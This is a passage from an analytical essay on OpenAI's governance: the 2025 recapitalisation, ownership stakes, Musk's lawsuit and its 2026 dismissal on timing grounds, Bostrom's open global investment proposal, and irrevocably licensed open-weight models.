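People disagree about whether this was a failure of governance. Critics of OpenAI point out that the board existed to stop an executive it did not trust, and that it failed as soon as it tried. Altman's supporters can reply that four people had endangered the company without giving its staff a convincing reason. The employees' motives were mixed, because Altman's dismissal threatened a deal in which many of them were about to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. In either case, the board's legal power to choose the chief executive was of little use without staff willing to work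 for the replacement.

### The 2025 recapitalisation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to remove the limit on profits and end the nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would receive shares and use the money from them for charitable work in fields such as science and education. OpenAI said it needed the change to raise enough money. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, could halve its promised investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

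Former employees and other critics opposed the plan in an open letter, "Not For Private Gain". They argued that the nonprofit could best pursue its mission by controlling the company, and that no number of shares would make up for losing that control. They asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, to intervene. OpenAI sent legal demands for information to six nonprofits that opposed the change, and the nonprofits called this an attempt to silence them.

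In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors tried to buy control by offering $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, but the board refused. That May, after discussions with the two attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the rest of the plan on 28 October.

| Structure | Who has the last word | Limit on investors' profits |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, 2015–2019 | The nonprofit's board | No investors |
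| Capped-profit company, 2019–2025 | The nonprofit's board, through the company that managed the business | 100 times the investment for the first investors |
| Public benefit corporation, since October 2025 | The nonprofit's board, by appointing and removing the company's directors | None |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors and can remove them at any time. A committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model it considers unsafe. Under terms the attorneys general obtained, the company's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions.

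At first, the Foundation owned about 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent. By late 2026 the figures were 22.5, 23.3 and 54.2 per cent. The Foundation's and Microsoft's percentages had both fallen by about a seventh, as they would if the company had sold new shares to others. The Foundation's smaller stake did not reduce its power to appoint directors, and someone who bought every other share in OpenAI still could not appoint any.

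The weakness is in who runs the Foundation, which is responsible for supervising the company. In April 2026 all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves. Altman is on both boards, and no outside group elects the Foundation's directors. He received no shares in the recapitalisation, so if he dominates OpenAI, he does not do so as its owner. His influence comes from his job, his allies and what happened the last time a board dismissed him.

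At the end of 2025, the Foundation had $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a New York Times report on its latest tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It had started the year with about $14 million. It gave away about $41 million that year, though it had held the new shares for only two months.

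Whether the nonprofit gained financially depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old limits had capped payments to investors and staff at $1 trillion in total, with the rest going to the nonprofit. If the company eventually paid out $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under those limits, whereas a 22.5 per cent stake would bring it $270 billion. If the company paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the limits but only about $1.1 trillion from its stake. Removing the limits therefore costs the nonprofit most if OpenAI becomes enormously rich by building AGI, which is the outcome the limits were meant for.

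OpenAI also gave up its old protection against Microsoft. The nonprofit's board could once end Microsoft's rights by declaring that AGI existed. The 2025 agreement required an independent panel to verify any claim that OpenAI had built AGI, and in April 2026 the two companies dropped the AGI clause. They could change their contract whenever both agreed, and the public had no say because it was not a party to it.

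### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024 and filed a new suit in federal court that August. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his investment in OpenAI's early years at $38 million, while Musk counted $44 million up to 2020. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business for their own gain. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. OpenAI also countersued, accusing Musk, who had by then founded the competitor xAI, of trying to slow it down for his own benefit.

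In a motion filed on 17 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to rule in its favour without a trial. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026) reports that she said at the hearing in January 2026 that a jury must decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not become a for-profit company.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on the merits of his complaint, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims (DW, 2026). She said that a substantial amount of evidence supported the jury's finding.

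The time limit set a different cut-off date for each claim. The American Bazaar gives the dates as 5 August 2021, 14 November 2021 and 5 August 2022. OpenAI argued that any harm to Musk had happened before then. The capped-profit company and Microsoft's first investment both dated from 2019, and in September 2020 Musk had written on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

If Musk had won, the judge could have ordered major remedies. NPR reported that he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman to lose their posts, and the court to dismantle the for-profit company (Ruwitch, 2026). So a founding promise might have had real force if the court had found that Altman made one and broke it.

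Musk said he would appeal and insisted that "the only question is WHEN" Altman and Brockman stole the charity, though no court has found that they did. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported on 26 May that Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and that the trial court might still hear his separate claims about competition. There seems to have been no ruling on an appeal since. Appeal courts are generally reluctant to overturn findings of fact, and when somebody should have sued is largely a question of fact.

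Musk could afford years of litigation and had the founders' emails, but he lost because he sued too late. An ordinary donor or volunteer would have had less evidence and far less money. The attorneys general had an easier task because enforcing a charity's purpose is part of their job and OpenAI needed their approval to restructure. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's case but helped win 2025 settlement terms that included the nonprofit's continued control.

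### Bostrom's proposal to sell shares to the world

In 2025 Nick Bostrom proposed a way to spread control of AGI without relying on a founder's promise. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. The companies can keep their code secret. The host government regulates them but commits not to seize them, and data centres in several countries would make seizure harder. The model might also cap a single country's holdings, for example at 20 per cent.

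Bostrom argues that property laws are older and better tested than any institution governments might invent for AGI. Powerful investors would have a personal reason to defend those laws, and rival countries could buy a stake in a leading project instead of only racing against it. He thinks the present system roughly resembles his model. OpenAI would come closer to it by selling shares to the public. It filed to do so in June 2026, but Altman has since delayed the sale until 2027.

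Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to compare this with a project owned by the US government. The coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population. If they shared a national project equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, so global investment would be slightly more equal.

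But this measure is a poor guide to control. Suppose one person had 51 per cent of a company's votes and everyone else on Earth shared the rest equally. That person would win every vote, even though the coefficient would be about 0.51, which suggests far more equality than either of Bostrom's alternatives.

Small shareholders would gain very little control. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, 85 million people would each have to invest $1,000 to own a tenth of the company together. Many would invest through funds, which usually vote on their behalf. Bostrom notes that three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in the largest US companies. He suggests that charities and national funds could buy shares for people too poor to invest, and use democratic procedures to decide how to vote.

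His model also allows some shares to carry more votes than others, and in his illustration the three classes have 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Suppose a company issued 900,000 shares of the first class, 98,000 of the second and 2,000 of the third. The third class would have about 52 per cent of the votes with 0.2 per cent of the shares. A founder who held all of those shares would control the company, no matter how many countries had invested in it.

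Shareholders could still gain a right that OpenAI's early donors lacked. Delaware law lets shareholders sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its purpose against profit. If the company's shares are not publicly traded, those suing must together own at least 2 per cent of them, a stake that for OpenAI would have cost about $17 billion in March 2026. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough, so 2,000 people with $1,000 each could sue. Winning would be difficult because directors have wide discretion over the balance.

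Small investors would therefore get a share of the profits and perhaps a chance to be heard in court. Chris McKinstry promised Mindpixel's volunteers something similar, but they were to earn their shares by contributing, while Bostrom's shareholders would need spare money to buy theirs.

### What OpenAI cannot take back

OpenAI has released a few models that neither Altman nor a future owner can withdraw. In 2019 it held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse, then published the weights. In 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b under the Apache License 2.0, which grants an "irrevocable" copyright license. People can keep running these models without having to prove what anyone promised Musk or persuade a board to act.

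A licence gives them no say over the next model, though. The nonprofit's board can direct future work, but only if its directors are independent enough to overrule the executives and the staff will accept the decision. A founder who wants later versions to stay open can combine copyleft with many copyright holders, as the Linux kernel does. An AI offered only as an online service, however, would need an Affero licence like OpenCog's.
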